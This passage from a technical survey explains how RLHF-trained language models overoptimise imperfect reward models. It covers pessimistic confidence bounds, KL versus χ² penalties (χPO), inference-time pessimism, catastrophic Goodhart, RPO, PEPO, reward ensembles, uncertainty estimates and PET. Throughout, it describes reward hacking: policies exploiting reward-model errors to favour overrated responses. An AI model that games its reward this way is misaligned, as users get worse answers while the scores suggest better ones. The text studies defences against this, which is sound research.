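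Systematic error in the feedback is a more serious problem, because the interval does not account for it. Jin and colleagues assume that the recorded rewards come from the true reward function, and Zhu and colleagues assume the same of people's comparisons. Suppose B's confident tone misleads labellers into judging it as if it were worth 1.5. After 1,700 comparisons, the interval for B would be about 1.5 ± 0.1. Its lower bound of 1.4 would exceed A's, so the pessimistic rule would choose B.

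A developer could widen every interval by a fixed allowance for bias, but this lowers every lower bound by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. Pessimism helps against bias only if the developer knows which kinds of response it affects and can penalise those more heavily.

Critics can also object that caution discourages good new ideas, as the loss of C illustrates. This is hard to avoid with a fixed dataset. The labels on C are compatible with its being far better or far worse than A, so a learner that chose it would risk giving the user a far worse answer. The difficulty comes more from new features than from new wording, as response 4 in Zhu and colleagues' problem shows.

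The objection is much stronger when the learner can get new labels. If labellers judge only the responses it chooses, a pessimistic learner in the running example picks A from the start and never learns about B or C. It avoids greedy choice's early losses on B, but it also ends up stuck on A. Jin and colleagues point out that their penalty is the usual exploration bonus with its sign reversed, so the same estimate of uncertainty could identify which responses to test.

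### How greedy sampling can still succeed

Zhu and colleagues' failure result is compatible with the guarantees for greedy sampling, although both concern methods that use the estimates without adjustment. Their result is for a policy that always gives the top-scoring response, with no penalty for leaving the reference policy. The guarantees for greedy sampling depend on a bounded ratio between the policy and the reference policy, and Wu and colleagues point out that this ratio can be infinite without the KL penalty.

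Both results can hold on the same four responses. Suppose the reference policy resembles the data, giving responses 1 and 2 about half the time each, response 3 once in 10,000 times, and response 4 never. With β = 1, the best KL-penalised policy also almost always gives response 1 or 2. After the unlucky label, greedy sampling produces nearly the same policy, with a KL-regularised regret of about 0.0002. But both policies have an average reward about 1.05 below response 4's, and KL-regularised regret does not include that loss.

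The penalty alone would not be enough if the data were unrepresentative. If the reference policy gave all four responses equally often, the KL-regularised regret after the unlucky label would be about 0.60, and further comparisons of responses 1 and 2 would not reduce it. This is also consistent with Wu and colleagues' offline guarantee, which requires data that represent the reference policy's responses.

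A learner can also combine pessimism with a KL penalty by subtracting the allowance for uncertainty from each estimate and putting the result into the usual formula for the KL-penalised policy. In the running example, with a uniform reference policy and β = 1, this raises the average true value of the responses from 0.72 to 0.84. With β = 0.1, the average rises from 0.21 to 1.00, because greedy sampling then produces B 98% of the time, while the pessimistic version almost always produces A.

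In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove that this combination comes within ε of the best KL-regularised value with a number of labels proportional to 1/ε. The data need to cover only the best KL-regularised policy, and a matching lower bound shows that the number of labels must depend on how well the data cover it. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reports that, without pessimism, known guarantees with this rate either require the data to cover all policies or contain a factor exponential in η = 1/β.

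The pessimistic guarantee also remains useful when the KL penalty is very weak. For K responses to one prompt, let C be the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best KL-penalised policy to its probability under the reference policy. Ji and colleagues show that, apart from logarithmic factors, the loss is of order ηKC/n when η is below about √(n/(KC)), and of order √(KC/n) above that. With 10,000 labels and K = C = 3, both expressions equal 0.03 at the changeover, where η is about 33. The offline guarantee for greedy sampling has a factor of e^η, which is about 2 × 10¹⁴ at the same η.

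## What staying close to the reference policy does and does not correct

Developers of large language models rarely have a trustworthy lower bound on the reward of every response, but they almost always use a KL penalty. The penalty can be seen as a form of pessimism that doesn't require such a bound. People usually label responses from the reference policy or one close to it, so a policy that stays nearby mostly gives the kinds of response the reward model was trained on. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) say in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty's main purpose is to limit the harm from reward errors.

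In the running example, a reference policy that resembles the labelled data keeps the overrated response B rare only when β is large enough. Suppose the reference policy produces A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each. With β = 1, greedy sampling then produces B 1.5% of the time, compared with 49% under a uniform reference policy. B's share rises to 36% with β = 0.1 and to 97% with β = 0.05.

Closeness to the reference policy is a weak measure of certainty. The penalty depends only on how far the policy moves probability, not on how many people have judged a response. If the reference policy is uniform, the penalty is the same for moving towards the well-tested A as for moving towards the barely tested B. Even when the reference policy matches the data, a large increase in the probability of a rare response adds very little to the KL divergence.

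### A small distance that hides a large error

Suppose the reference policy gives some response with probability 10⁻⁶, and training raises this to 0.01. The response's term in the KL divergence is 0.01 · log(10,000), or about 0.09. Yet the policy now gives the response 10,000 times as often, and even a large dataset may contain no labels for it.

The χ² (chi-squared) distance reacts much more strongly. It depends on the coverage coefficient

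C(π) = average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from π

which equals 1 when the two policies are identical. In the example, the rare response alone adds 0.01 · 10,000 = 100 to C. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so a ratio of 10,000 counts as only 9.2.

C is also directly related to the harm that reward errors can do. Let ε be the root mean square error of the reward model over the reference policy's responses. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

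average error over responses from π ≤ ε · √C(π)

Suppose ε is 0.01. The reward model can still overrate the rare response by 10, because 10⁻⁶ · 10² equals 0.01². Giving that response 1% of the time raises the policy's estimated value by 0.1 and may add nothing to its true value. An error of 0.1 is the largest that the inequality allows when C is about 100. With β = 0.1, the move adds less than 0.01 to the KL penalty, so the estimated value still rises after subtracting the penalty.

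### χ²-preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, therefore propose penalising the χ² distance. In its simplest form, the new objective is

(average r̂(x, y) over responses drawn from π) − (β/2) · C(π)

and its solution is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max{0, r̂(x, y) − λ} / β

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. An increase in r̂ now raises a response's probability in a straight line instead of exponentially. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the policy can give a response at most 11 times as often as the reference policy does. Under the KL penalty the limit is about 22,000 times.

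The guarantee follows from comparing two rates of growth. As the policy moves away from the reference, its value can be overestimated by up to ε√C, while the penalty grows in proportion to C. The possible overestimate minus the penalty therefore never exceeds ε²/(2β), however far the policy moves. Write π* for any policy we want to compete with and C* for its coverage coefficient. The learned policy falls short of π* by at most

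ε√C* + βC*/2 + ε²/(2β)

A large β makes the second term large because the penalty keeps the policy away from π*. A small β makes the third term large because the policy exploits errors. Setting β = ε/√C* balances the two terms and gives a total of 2ε√C*. With ε = 0.05 and C* = 4, the loss is at most 0.2. Only the coverage of π* matters, as with the pessimistic rule based on lower bounds, but the learner doesn't need to construct a confidence set.

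Huang and colleagues turn this into a practical method called χPO by changing one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO represents the reward of a response as β log(π/π_ref), and χPO represents it as β[π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)]. The logarithm remains because a pure χ² penalty can set a probability to exactly zero, after which the response's reward can no longer be worked out from the policy. χPO also clips very large reward differences. With n comparisons from the reference policy, its loss is at most of order

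V · e^(2R) · √(C* · log(|Π|/δ) / n)

Here R is the range of true rewards, V limits the reward differences the candidate policies can imply, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which lopsided comparisons carry little information. Reaching this rate also requires knowing C* when choosing β. Otherwise the bound is weaker, with C* in place of √C*.

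A problem from Huang and colleagues with four possible responses illustrates the difference. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. With 100 comparisons, it gives a good response worth 1 and a bad one worth 0 only 0.5% of the time each. The rest of the time it gives another response worth 0. About 13% of datasets contain neither rare response, and the learner then cannot tell which of the two is good. The table shows the loss from a wrong guess, compared with always giving the safe response.

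| β | KL: share of bad response | KL: loss | χ²: share of bad response | χ²: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.50 | 5.9% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.30 | 3.5% | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 6.1% | 0.08 | 2.0% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.19 | 0.9% | 0.19 |

Both policies use the same mistaken reward model. No choice of β brings the KL-penalised policy's loss much below 0.08, because a weak penalty allows the bad response and a strong one keeps the worthless common response. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder version in which DPO does badly at every β.

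The experiment used a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries. The figures are win rates against a baseline, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO's advantage is large where DPO overoptimises. But at the standard setting in the first row, which is also the best for each method, the difference is within the margin of error. Equal values of β also don't mean equal restraint, since χPO adds a second penalty to DPO's. The experiment is better evidence that χPO tolerates a badly chosen β than that it produces better summaries when both methods are well tuned.

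The stronger χ² penalty also suppresses excellent responses that are rare under the reference policy, because neither penalty depends on whether a high score is correct. If an excellent response has probability 10⁻⁶ under the reference policy and β = 0.1, the KL-penalised policy can give it about 2% of the time, but the χ²-penalised policy can give it only about 0.001% of the time.

The χ² penalty also works as pessimism only if the labels come from the reference policy. In the running example with β = 0.1, the χ²-penalised policy gives B 5% of the time when the reference policy resembles the data, compared with 36% under the KL penalty. When the reference policy is uniform, it gives B every time, which is slightly worse than the 98% under the KL penalty. C is never chosen in either case, because its estimate is too low.

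Good coverage of one policy is also not enough if no single hidden value explains people's choices. Huang and colleagues construct two such problems and prove that any method does badly on at least one of them, no matter how many comparisons it has.

### Pessimism when selecting a response

The same penalty can be applied without training the policy at all. Best-of-N selection has only one setting, N, which controls both how widely it searches and how hard it exploits the reward model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues show that its loss is at most of order

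R · C* · log(R/ε) / N + ε√N

where R is now the maximum reward. The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. Even with the best N, the loss can be of order ε^(2/3), when the lowest achievable is of order ε. If ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

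Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, draws N responses from the reference policy and scores each with the learned reward r̂. It then finds the λ for which the average of max{0, r̂ − λ}/β over the sample is 1. It goes through the responses, accepting each with probability proportional to max{0, r̂ − λ}, and returns the first one it accepts.

Suppose four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and β = 0.1. Then λ is 0.5, the two lower responses have weight zero, and the responses scoring 0.6 and 0.8 have weights in the ratio 1 to 3. The method returns the top-scoring response 75% of the time and the next one 25%, whereas best-of-4 always returns the top one.

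As the number of sampled responses, N, grows, the procedure more closely approximates the χ²-penalised policy, which doesn't depend on N. Drawing more responses therefore cannot push the loss above a fixed bound. With a suitable β, this bound is of order ε√C*, which Huang and colleagues prove is the best possible up to a constant. The number of draws required grows in proportion to R/β with the χ² penalty, but can be about e^(R/β) with a KL penalty. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these are about 10 and 22,000 draws, before constants and logarithms.

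Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic method on mathematics and science questions with known answers, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 draws per question. They measured changes in accuracy relative to the reference policy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9% (± 0.9%). With the largest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the pessimistic method 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Many of the other differences were also not significant, even though the pessimistic method was given the best β while best-of-N used a fixed, large N.

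Huang and colleagues suspect that right-or-wrong questions are an easy case for best-of-N. The theory predicts a larger gap when a few responses are much better than the other acceptable ones, but these experiments did not test this prediction.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

The KL penalty's weakness on rare responses becomes extreme when reward errors have heavy tails. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). Kwa and colleagues prove that if estimated rewards are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high estimated reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

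The construction takes all responses that score above a threshold t and scales up their total probability to c/t, where c is a chosen constant. Since these responses each score more than t, they add at least about c to the average. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) · log(1 / P(score > t))

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t increases while the gain remains.

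For example, let the probability of a score above t be 1/t³ and let c = 10. With t = 1,000, the policy gives these extreme responses 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, it gives them once in 100,000 responses, and the divergence is only 0.0003. The average estimated reward rises by more than 10 in both cases.

If true values have light tails, a policy at such a small KL divergence must have almost the same average true value as the reference policy, so all the apparent improvement is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A χ² penalty would rule out this example, because the coefficient C is about 100,000 at the lower threshold and 100 million at the higher one, rising as the KL divergence falls.

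If the reward model's errors and the true values are independent and both have light tails, weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit, as long as true values have no upper limit. But independence is a demanding condition, and the result can fail without it. If large errors occur only on responses of middling value, selecting for very high scores mostly yields middling responses with large errors, even when the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true value.

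Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score another 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

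Random samples seldom reach the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. The highest-scoring one was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from Llama 7B-chat. That policy would raise the average estimated reward by only about 0.02, a very small gain for the KL penalty it would incur.

These tests covered only two models and could not search all possible texts. They also measured the tails of the scores, which are only indirect evidence about the tails of the errors. Still, the results make heavy tails a less likely explanation for ordinary overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues suggest instead that errors depend on true value, because a policy optimised for high scores finds features that people dislike.

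The theorem proves that a catastrophic policy exists, but not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think training against the usual objective is more likely to raise the KL divergence and the reward together. They expect more trouble if developers fix a target for the KL divergence, as Ziegler and colleagues did. A bounded reward prevents the problem but can misrepresent the goal. For example, capping a trading system's penalty for losses would make a ruinous loss score the same as a large one.

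### DPO and a supervised loss

DPO fits its policy's implied reward to the comparisons without allowing for uncertainty. It can therefore favour a response that nobody has judged, as Rafailov and colleagues' three-response example showed. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, whose only comparison has response a beating response b. Whatever the value of β, DPO's loss is lowest when the policy never gives b, so most of the probability can go to the unjudged response c, the worst of the three.

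Liu and colleagues start from a pessimistic objective and derive a simple correction. They imagine an opponent who chooses the reward function r after seeing the policy. The opponent wants the policy to look bad, but pays for any reward function that fits the comparisons poorly. The learner looks for the policy that does best against this opponent:

max over π, min over r, of η · [average r under π − average r under π_base − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r)

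L(r) is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Here η sets the weight of pessimism and is unrelated to 1/β. The baseline policy π_base plays a role similar to that of the reference vector in Zhu and colleagues' method.

The problem looks impractical, but it simplifies in three steps. Under certain conditions on the reward functions, the order of the maximum and the minimum can be swapped without changing the answer. The inner problem is then the ordinary KL-penalised one, whose best policy π_r has a known formula and whose maximum is β log Z. That leaves the terms η · [β log Z − average r under π_base] + L(r). The formula for π_r also gives r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z, so log Z cancels. Apart from a constant, the result is

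ηβ · (average of −log π(y|x) over responses from π_base) + DPO loss

The first term is the loss used in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the ones to imitate, and call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO). In the three-response example, the extra term rewards probability on a, so the policy always gives a and never c.

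They prove that the loss relative to any well-covered policy shrinks as 1/√n, and report that RPO consistently improved on DPO when they trained two versions of the Zephyr chat model. The guarantee depends on the conditions that allow the swap, which hold if, for example, mixing any two candidate reward functions gives another candidate. Huang and colleagues (2024) point out that the conditions behind such guarantees are unrealistic for language models, and that DPO with a supervised loss fails in their four-response problem. The problem has only two candidate reward functions, and the resulting policies give the safe response exactly the same probability. Imitating the safe response therefore doesn't help choose between them, and each puts too much probability on the rare response it favours.

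### When nobody knows where the data came from

χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference policy produced the labelled responses, and RPO's assumes that the data cover the baseline policy well. Developers often train on responses from other models. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, contains responses from many language models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, replace distance from the reference policy with disagreement between several policies. Their method, PEPO, divides the comparisons into L separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. A small offset in the loss makes each policy's implied reward differences slightly more cautious. PEPO then scores each response by its lowest implied reward across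 the policies, after putting the rewards on a common scale. Leaving out that rescaling, the combined policy is

π_out(y|x) ∝ min{π₁(y|x), …, π_L(y|x)}

Suppose two policies are trained on different labels in the running example. The first gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The minima are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, so after normalisation the combined policy gives A 71% of the time and B and C 14% each. A gains because both policies favour it. B and C each lose the higher probability that one of the policies gave them, so this form of caution also works against the underrated response.

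Summing the minima over all possible texts is infeasible, but PEPO can sample without the sum. It draws a response from one policy and accepts it with probability equal to the minimum for that response divided by the probability that policy gave it. In the example, it accepts 70% of draws. If the policies disagree strongly, it rejects most draws and takes much longer to answer.

Barla and colleagues prove that the loss relative to any policy π* shrinks as 1/√n and depends on how well the data cover π*. The learner doesn't need to know the distribution of the data or C*. The loss can shrink as 1/n when the KL penalty is strong. But the proof treats every prompt and response separately, and the number of comparisons it requires grows with the number of prompts multiplied by the square of the number of responses. That is far too many for a language model. The proof also requires more policies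 than the experiments used. Even with one prompt, three responses and 95% confidence, it requires 19, while two or three worked best in practice.

Barla and colleagues trained models with 7 to 34 billion parameters and measured their win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions. DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then fell sharply, while PEPO's levelled off when L was large enough. Stopping DPO when its loss on held-out comparisons was lowest did not solve the problem, because the model did not give its best responses at that point. The table compares PEPO with the two earlier remedies, each at its best point in training.

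| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The training data came from UltraFeedback rather than from the reference policy, so the other two methods lost their guarantees. In a small synthetic problem where the reference policy did generate the data, PEPO's advantage narrowed. This supports Barla and colleagues' explanation, but PEPO also combines several models when it answers, and an ensemble may do better for reasons unrelated to pessimism. The main experiments also took the minimum one token at a time, which is faster than the exact sampling procedure but only approximates the policy in the proof.

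On the two 7-billion-parameter models, using more than two policies lowered the win rate because each policy then learned from fewer comparisons. PEPO also does not produce a single set of model weights, so developers cannot easily train its output further. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any DPO-like method can combine χPO's guarantee for large, general policy classes with PEPO's independence from the source of the data.

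## Measuring reward uncertainty and penalising it

The KL and χ² penalties do not depend on how many people have judged a response. To account for that number, a penalty needs an uncertainty estimate for each score, but an ordinary reward model outputs only the score. Researchers have several ways of trying to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, rather than the disagreement among labellers that remains however many labels they collect.

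### Ensembles and three ways to combine them

The most common way to measure reward uncertainty is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and see how much their scores differ. The models usually learn from the same comparisons and differ only in random details, such as initial weights and data order. Their scores should be similar where the comparisons determine the score, and differ where the models extrapolate.

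For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size were almost equally accurate on new comparisons from the same source as the training data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as reinforcement learning changed the policy. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that ten reward models built separately on the same 2-billion-parameter language model also gave different scores to identical responses.

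Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning an ensemble's scores into one reward:

- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation

Suppose eight of ten models score a response at 2 and the other two score it at 0. The mean is 1.6 and the minimum is 0. The variance is 0.64, so with λ = 0.5 the third rule gives 1.28.

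A single model that greatly overrates a response can still raise the mean score, so taking the mean is not pessimistic. The minimum score is safe as long as at least one model does not overrate the response, but it ignores the other models' scores.

Taking the minimum also requires all the scores to be on the same scale. Training on comparisons leaves the constant added to each prompt's scores undetermined, so one model's scores may all be 5 points lower than the others' for no meaningful reason. The minimum would then just be that model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

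### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules approximate the same formula. They replace the single score for a response with a probability distribution p over its possible rewards. An imaginary opponent may swap p for a less favourable distribution Q, but pays β · KL(Q ‖ p) for doing so. The effective reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

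r̃ = minimum over Q of [average r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p)]

The solution uses the same algebra as the KL-penalised policy. Let Q* be the distribution proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/β), which gives extra weight to low rewards. The expression in brackets then equals

−β log E[exp(−r/β)] + β · KL(Q ‖ Q*)

where E is the average under p. The second term is never negative and is zero when Q = Q*, so the minimum is

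r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

When β is very large, the opponent can't afford to change p, and r̃ approaches the mean. When β is close to zero, changes cost almost nothing, and r̃ approaches the lowest reward that p allows, which for an ensemble is the minimum score. In between, expanding the logarithm gives

r̃ ≈ mean − variance/(2β)

This is the third rule with λ = 1/(2β), and it is exact if p is normal. The next term in the expansion depends on how lopsided the distribution is, and it matters more as β shrinks. The table shows both versions applied to the ten models above.

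| β | Exact formula | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −1.60 |

In the last row, the approximation is far below 0, which is the lowest score any of the ten models gave. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as the default, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small, and a typical ensemble has too few models to estimate the shape of the distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate. With five models and normally distributed scores, the estimate has a relative error of about 71%, and reducing this to 10% would take about 200 models.

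In the running example, treating the half-widths of the intervals as standard deviations and setting β = 1 gives

- A: 1.0 − 0.1²/2 = 0.995
- B: 1.4 − 1.3²/2 = 0.555
- C: 0.4 − 1.3²/2 = −0.445

A now ranks first. With a uniform reference policy, the KL-penalised policy based on these scores gives A 53% of the time, B 34% and C 13%. The true values are 1.0, 0.2 and 1.6, so the policy's responses are worth 0.80 on average. Greedy sampling, which uses the unadjusted estimates in the same formula, gives A 33% of the time, B 49% and C 18%, for an average of 0.72.

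This result depends on exaggerating the uncertainty. B's actual standard deviation is about 0.66, which gives it an effective reward of 1.18 at β = 1, so it still ranks first. B falls below A only when β is less than about 0.55. Hahami and colleagues use a single β for both the policy's KL penalty and the opponent's penalty, but they acknowledge that the two have different roles and could take different values. A developer who wants more caution can therefore lower the opponent's penalty without weakening the policy's KL penalty. The paper contains no experiments, so it explains what each rule assumes but does not show which works best.

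### Early experiments with ensembles

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules with five reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The main experiments used reward models with 44 million parameters, and the labels covered 46,000 prompts. In half the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to simulate disagreement between people.

The first experiments used best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result for a single reward model. Taking the minimum score across the ensemble or penalising variance showed no overoptimisation in either case, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy.

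Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, both pessimistic rules reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times stronger to stop overoptimisation, and the final gold score was much lower.

The variance penalty helped because it limited how much the five models' scores diverged. When the policy optimised their mean score on noisy labels, the variance between their scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value. With the penalty, it rose by only about 20%. Four models worked noticeably better than three, but a fifth added little.

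Several full reward models take up a lot of memory, so researchers have looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews three designs: several output layers on one shared network, several low-rank adapters, and a single model made by averaging the weights of several others. In an earlier comparison, adapters protected better against reward hacking than separate output layers did. Averaging the weights makes the reward model more robust, but it provides no measure of disagreement because it leaves only one score.

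A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, where B and A are much thinner matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction has rank 8, the adapter has only 0.4% as many numbers as W. But adapters that share a base model tend to give similar scores. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains five adapters together and encourages them to differ. Training favours a large nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) for their stacked A matrices, which increases when the adapters' rows point in different directions.

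The UP-RLHF method subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of the five scores from their mean and keeps the usual KL penalty. On Reddit summaries, with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and four random seeds, optimising the mean alone still led to clear overoptimisation. Adding the uncertainty penalty removed the overoptimisation and produced a higher gold score.

With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the ensemble of diverse adapters raised accuracy on new comparisons from 68.5% to 72.0%, but lowered calibration error only from 0.515 to 0.485. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy, so zero is perfect. These figures depend partly on how Zhai and colleagues rescaled the scores. Even so, a penalty based on poorly calibrated uncertainty can evidently still improve a policy.

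### Uncertainty from the last layer

A single reward model can also supply an estimate of its own uncertainty. Its last layer multiplies a vector of features, e(x, y), by learned weights to produce the score. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, treat the features as fixed and the weights as uncertain. The uncertainty of a score is then

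b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = λI + the sum of eeᵀ over all responses in the training data

Here b sets the confidence level and λ is a small constant. With a single feature and a negligible λ, a response whose feature value is 1 has uncertainty b/10 if the training data contain 100 such responses, and b if they contain only one. Developers can calculate M⁻¹ once in advance, so each new estimate takes little compute.

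The theory behind the formula assumes an infinitely wide network. M also counts each response separately, although comparisons show only differences between responses. If both responses in every pair shared some feature, the formula would give a low uncertainty for that feature's weight, even though the comparisons provide no information about it.

Zhang and colleagues checked the uncertainty estimate during policy training, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a 13-billion-parameter gold model. The estimated uncertainty generally rose as the gap between estimated and gold scores widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, with a similar total size, tracked the gap less well, particularly on summaries. Using five such models did not fix this problem.

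Their training method, adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO), applies the uncertainty to the policy as a whole. It looks for the policy that does best under the worst plausible weights, as Zhu and colleagues' rule does, and measures every score relative to a set of reference responses. This is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately, which can mean scoring one response with a low weight on length and another with a high weight, even though no single set of weights has both.

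The final test used reward models trained on human preferences, and GPT-4 and human labellers judged the policies' responses. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost against each alternative, and the remaining comparisons were ties. PPO is ordinary proximal policy optimisation.

| Alternative | Dialogue: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
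| Ensemble of three smaller models | 43% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |
| LoRA ensemble | 65.5% / 19% | 84% / 16% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

Much of AdvPO's large advantage on summaries seems to come from the reference responses, which were of high quality there. AdvPO beat a version of itself without reference responses about as decisively as it beat ordinary PPO, but its lead over PPO with the same reference responses was much smaller. That smaller lead is the best measure of what the uncertainty estimate contributes.

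### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the caution into the scores themselves. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning or PET, starts with an ordinary reward model r and continues to train it by minimising

(average r of best-of-N winners − average r of reference responses) + β · L(r)

L(r) is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and β here is the weight on fitting the comparisons. At each step, the current reward model picks the winner from N sampled responses, and training lowers the winners' scores relative to the reference responses' scores. If the comparisons strongly support a high score, lowering it would increase L(r), so the score stays high. A score with little support can fall with almost no increase in L(r).

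In principle, such a method needs a second model that keeps searching for responses the reward model overrates. Best-of-N doesn't need one, because selecting by r gives the highest average r that any selection scores could achieve.

The experiments tested PET on Reddit summaries with 1-billion-parameter models and N = 64. A larger language model judged whether each policy's summary was better than one written by a person.

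| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without | KL divergence without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 193 |
| PET | 36.0% | 40.8% | 114 |

Removing the KL penalty led to a very poor policy with the ordinary reward model but improved the policy trained with the PET model. A policy can therefore move far from the reference and still be good, which is evidence that the KL penalty sometimes rules out good policies. But PET's best result is only 0.6 points above the ordinary reward model's result with the penalty.

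PET did better on a second task, which was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The same model supplied the labels and measured success. PET scored 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for DPO and 92.8% for χPO. On summaries, PET scored 40.8%, slightly ahead of DPO at 38.8% and χPO at 39.2%.

The theory does not explain why PET worked without a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues prove that the best-of-N policy based on PET performs nearly as well as any other best-of-N policy that the data cover. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from the policy it samples, whereas the policy trained without a penalty reached 114, and no theorem covers that policy. The experiments were also limited to small models and a fixed set of labels.

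### Calibrated intervals

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if its 90% intervals contain the right answer about 90% of the time. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) achieve this in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* with conformal prediction, which adjusts intervals using held-out data. Their reward model learns from numerical ratings and predicts a range of quantiles for each rating instead of one value. They set aside 20% of the training data and choose the interval size that covers at least 90% of the held-out ratings. The intervals remain wider for responses whose ratings are harder to predict.

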